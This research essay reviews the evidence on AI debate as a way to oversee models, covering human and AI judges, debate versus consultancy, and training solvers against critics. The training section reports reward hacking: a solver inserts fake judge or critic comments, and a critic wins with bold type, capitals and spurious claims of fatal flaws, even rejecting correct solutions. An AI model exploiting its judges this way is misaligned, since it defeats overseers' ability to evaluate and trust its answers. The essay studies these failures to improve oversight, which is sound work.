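Models are under pressure to win approval, and debate tries to make that pressure help the judge by rewarding a second AI system for finding flaws in the first one's answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

### The argument and its premise

In the kitchen example, once an opponent has pointed out the thin wire, the homeowner only has to decide whether it can safely carry 20 amps. Headings and a confident tone shouldn't make the bad advice persuasive, because the opponent will attack the advice itself and can say which of the five citations don't support it. Proponents of debate expect a system that faces such an opponent to learn that right answers are easier to defend.

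Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how developers might use debate to argue that an AI system won't take seriously harmful actions. Their argument requires, among other things, "good human input". Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that an objection helps only if the judge recognises that it is right.

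*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. If that answer is false, better debaters don't help, because they only find it more reliably. According to AISI, false answers could win in early tests with human debaters, because dishonest debaters could use ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws.

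The judge must also recognize when an objection is wrong. Suppose that 75 of a model's 100 answers are right and that its opponent objects to all 100. If the judge rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, about 79 verdicts will be correct. If the judge rejects the same 60% of the wrong answers but 30% of the right ones, only about 68 verdicts will be correct, fewer than the 75 the judge would get by accepting every answer.

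If a model is right 75% of the time, debate increases the number of correct judgments only if objections to wrong answers succeed more than three times as often as objections to right ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, they must succeed more than nine times as often. An overseer who mainly fears dangerous mistakes might accept fewer correct judgments overall, but would then reject many right answers.

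### Human judges and skilful arguments

Two experiments from October 2026 tested debate with human judges. Liu and colleagues had two AI systems argue about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. The 369 judges had not read the story. Each judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit. In most debates, one side used one of four techniques chosen to exploit known biases, such as a liking for long answers or technical vocabulary.

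On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used a technique (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect used the techniques equally often, so the shift favoured whoever used them, whether or not they were right. In an otherwise even debate, the side using a technique would win about 59% of the time.

No single technique had a reliable effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and the largest, for longer speeches, had an interval from −0.8 to 22.3. Liu and colleagues also kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had turned none the other way, so a typical attempt would probably have less effect. The selected debates may still be the better guide to a debater trained to win, because training also favors attempts that sway the judge.

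All the debates came from four stories, and the main analysis doesn't account for differences in the effect between them. Some of the techniques changed the reasoning as well as the wording, so the 8.6 points are not purely an effect of presentation cues.

The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This difference looks larger than the effect of the techniques, but it may not be due to speaking order. The order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and the first two may have been easier.

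Together, the two figures imply that about 52% of verdicts were correct, hardly better than guessing. The cases were hard because the innocent suspect in each was the one earlier readers of the story had suspected most. Nobody judged the cases without a debate, so the experiment can't show whether debate helped.

About 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side had used a technique. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the technique may have protected them, or they may have rejected that side first and then looked for something wrong with it.

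### Human judges before and after a debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured whether people judge better after a debate than before it. They recruited 507 people for five versions of the experiment, on scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the consultancy version, a single copy argued for one of the statements, which could be the true or the false one.

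| Version | Correct before | Correct after | Reliable change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | No |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Debate, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |

The researchers calculated the group decisions in the two voting rows from answers they had already collected. Weighted voting gives more weight to the answers of more confident people.

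With only two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time. The researchers also selected participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. The people in the first row started at 41.3%, so guessing the second time would have raised them to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92, which gives the final 57.6% a margin of error of about ten points either way, so that figure by itself is not reliably better than guessing.

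The people who read a debate before a group discussion started at 52.0% correct, so a low starting point can't explain their rise to 63.0%. That rise was not statistically significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Across both kinds of participant, however, 61.3% of verdicts after a debate were correct, which is unlikely to be the result of guessing. Debate probably helped these people, but by an uncertain amount.

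Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the interval around the 58.4% result on those questions runs from 49% to 67%. They point out that the result is close to the one for ordinary debate, but the interval for the difference extends from about 15 points lower to 13 points higher, so the benefit could have been much smaller on the related questions.

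Debate can help people on average and still reward style. Liu and colleagues did not measure what people believed beforehand, and Carro and colleagues did not vary how skilfully each side argued. Suppose, for illustration, that the 8.6-point shift applied to the 57.6% accuracy after a debate. People would be right 66% of the time when only the truthful side used a technique, and 49% of the time, no better than guessing, when only the false side did. If each side were equally likely to use one, average accuracy would stay at 57.6%, so debate would still help overall.

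### When the only adviser is wrong

How debate compares with consultancy depends on how often the lone consultant is wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, half of them with mainstream views on the subject and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to relevant sources, and the judges could ask questions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies.

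The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Rahman and colleagues report these cases separately, and combining their figures gives a final accuracy of 84% when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people responded in the same way to a more reliable consultant, consultancy would become more accurate than debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, people's accuracy would be about 79%.

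Consultancy could still be the worse form of oversight. When a wrong consultant contradicted people who had started with the right answer, about half gave it up. If the goal is to catch a usually reliable model's mistakes, the relevant comparison is between debate's 70% and the 37% for a wrong consultant, not the average for all consultants.

Most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from people with mainstream views. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptics ended 4.7 points higher after debate than after consultancy, a gap that chance could explain. An opposing argument doesn't always help. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, reading the model's arguments for both answers gave people no reliable advantage overall.

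### AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people, and Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from them, compared with 507 from people. Debate affected the AI judges in different ways. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (possibly by chance) and a small Gemma model's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it gives judges information they don't have, and the stronger AI judges probably had most of the facts already.

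*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps AI judges. It paired strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three of the five pairs, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. With debate, the judges in those pairs approved fewer wrong answers and rejected hardly any more right ones. In the other two pairs, debate made no difference.

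In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues say these judges summarised the objection as if it were testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish the pattern, but it would be worth looking for in people, because a judge who trusts the critic instead of checking is still relying on a shortcut. Rebuttals after the first criticism added nothing measurable.

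Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* reports that in a legal test of 20 AI judges, stronger advocate models won between 58% and 71% of cases on average. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*, which seems to describe the same test, says the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random. The stronger advocates' extra wins therefore came from their arguments, not from having the better side. Some of those arguments may have deserved to win, since a good advocate can find a real point that a weaker one misses.

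### Training a solver and a critic

Proponents want to use debate in training, where the pressure to win is strongest. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the solver argued alone, the judge's approval kept rising, but the solver's accuracy peaked early and then fell. The solver had learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's or critic's words, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time.

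Kenton and colleagues then also trained the same model to act as a critic. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, which may matter more, because a developer whose tasks have no known answers can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, showing the judge two solutions side by side let the solver exploit the judge faster than showing one.

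The critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote at length and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words kept training stable, but they restrict a critic whose valid objection takes longer to explain. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe, in a post of the same title, how the critic used bold type and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions.

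Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's honesty matters less than the solver's, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. They want the critic to attack every answer as hard as possible, like a "highly motivated defense attorney". That seems reasonable if the attacks teach the solver to be correct. But in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues summarise, the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

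Both training experiments used AI judges and problems with known answers. Human judges may be fooled less often by some of these tricks and more often by others, but neither experiment tested this.

### Allowing for human error

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks whether a debate protocol could tolerate mistakes by its human judges. In the theory of debate, a large question breaks down into many small ones, and people answer only a few of these. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of the small questions, and that nobody knows which. In symbols,

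Pr(the human answer to x is wrong) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ

One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Irving would let Bob replace the human answers to at most a fraction ε of questions with any answers he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any particular small set of human answers, including the wrong ones.

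Suppose Alice's case against the larger breaker rests on a single human judgement, that thin wire overheats at 20 amps. Bob can replace that judgement, and Alice then loses even though she is right. She would do better with several independent kinds of evidence, such as a wiring guide, a temperature measurement and an electrician's opinion, because Bob might not be able to replace them all.

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai suggested that the questions relevant to a claim might be such a tiny share of all questions that Bob could replace every one of them. Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could help estimate it for some questions. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little, which Irving admitted "isn't amazing".

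Errors that a debater can steer towards are a more serious problem, as Irving recognises. Debaters influence which questions people have to answer, so those questions may be very different from the ones people normally face. Suppose people get 100 out of 10,000 equally common questions wrong, so that ε is 1%. People will be wrong 20% of the time if the debaters steer towards a set of 500 that includes those 100, and every time if they steer towards only the 100. In general, if debate makes no question more than k times as common as usual, the error rate can rise to k × ε.

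Developers could instead apply the limit to the questions that trained debaters raise. They can observe those questions, but they would still have to assume or show that people get few of them wrong, and further training could change the questions again.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that debaters can steer verdicts by wording as well as by topic. People reached different verdicts on the same case depending on how one side argued. To account for this, Irving's model would have to count each wording as a separate question, and a debater could then search for wordings that people get wrong. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 42% of verdicts after debates were wrong, but this is not an estimate of Irving's ε, which concerns smaller and presumably easier questions.

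Irving has also said that systematic human bias can make debate fail before training begins. Debate is a shortcut for examining every branch of a huge argument. If biased human answers would lead to an unsafe conclusion even after a full examination, a faithful shortcut will reach the same conclusion.

### More judges

AISI's researchers now treat human error as a central problem in alignment. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that every stage of alignment training depends on human judgements whose psychology researchers have hardly examined. They name five bottlenecks: biased judgement that varies with context, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check answers. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal led by Voudouris, adds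 that researchers have rarely applied decades of work on bias to judgements of open-ended text.

Another AISI paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, considers AI systems that do safety research. Much of this research has no clear criteria for success, and people judge it in systematically flawed ways. The systems could therefore produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to. These AISI papers argue that the problem matters, but they don't measure how often people miss such errors.

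Using several judges might reduce the problem. Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in a 2026 paper, which Carro and colleagues summarise, that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might help. If judges make mistakes independently, a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge only when each judge is right more than half the time. If each is right 61% of the time, a majority of three will be right 66% of the time and a majority of seven 73%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the figures fall to 35% and 29%.

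People's confidence may help a jury decide whom to trust. Among participants who read debates in the study by Carro and colleagues, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all debate readers, but they gave only 27.6% of the verdicts. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

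Panels of AI judges have done less well. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain from increasing AI panels from three judges to seven.

In one study, when a panel consisted of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone was right gave in to the other two 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone was wrong switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels, lone judges who were right gave in 18.7% of the time, and those who were wrong switched 25.8% of the time. The mixed panels combined different models with different invented personalities, so either could explain the change. A human jury also needs members who make different mistakes, because extra jurors can't cancel the effect of a technique that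 sways most people.

### Debaters trained to win, with people as judges

Liu, Carro and Rahman, with their colleagues, tested human judges, but their debaters only followed instructions. Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters, but against an AI judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) comes closest to combining human judges with trained debaters. Its human and AI judges read debates about a story they could not see. Each debater used the best of 16 drafts of its arguments, and more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers. This is encouraging, but choosing among 16 drafts puts far less pressure on a debater than thousands of rounds of training. Debate also had more to contribute because the judges depended on the debaters to tell them what was in the story.

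A decisive experiment would train debaters to persuade people. Paying people to judge every training debate would be too expensive, so researchers would train a reward model on an initial set of human verdicts and use its scores to train the debaters. They would save copies of the debaters at several points in training and have new judges assess each copy's debates on questions with known answers. Other people would judge consultants trained the same way, or answer the questions without AI help. If each person judged one debate, about 360 verdicts per copy would give a good chance of detecting a fall in judges' accuracy from 70% to 60%.

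If the judges stayed accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but became less accurate with the trained consultants, debate would be protecting them. If accuracy fell with the debaters too, the researchers could test whether presentation was responsible by removing bold type and capitals from half of the debates and seeing whether those judges did better. They should also run the training both with and without a word limit, since the AI judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues needed one, and nobody knows whether human judges do.
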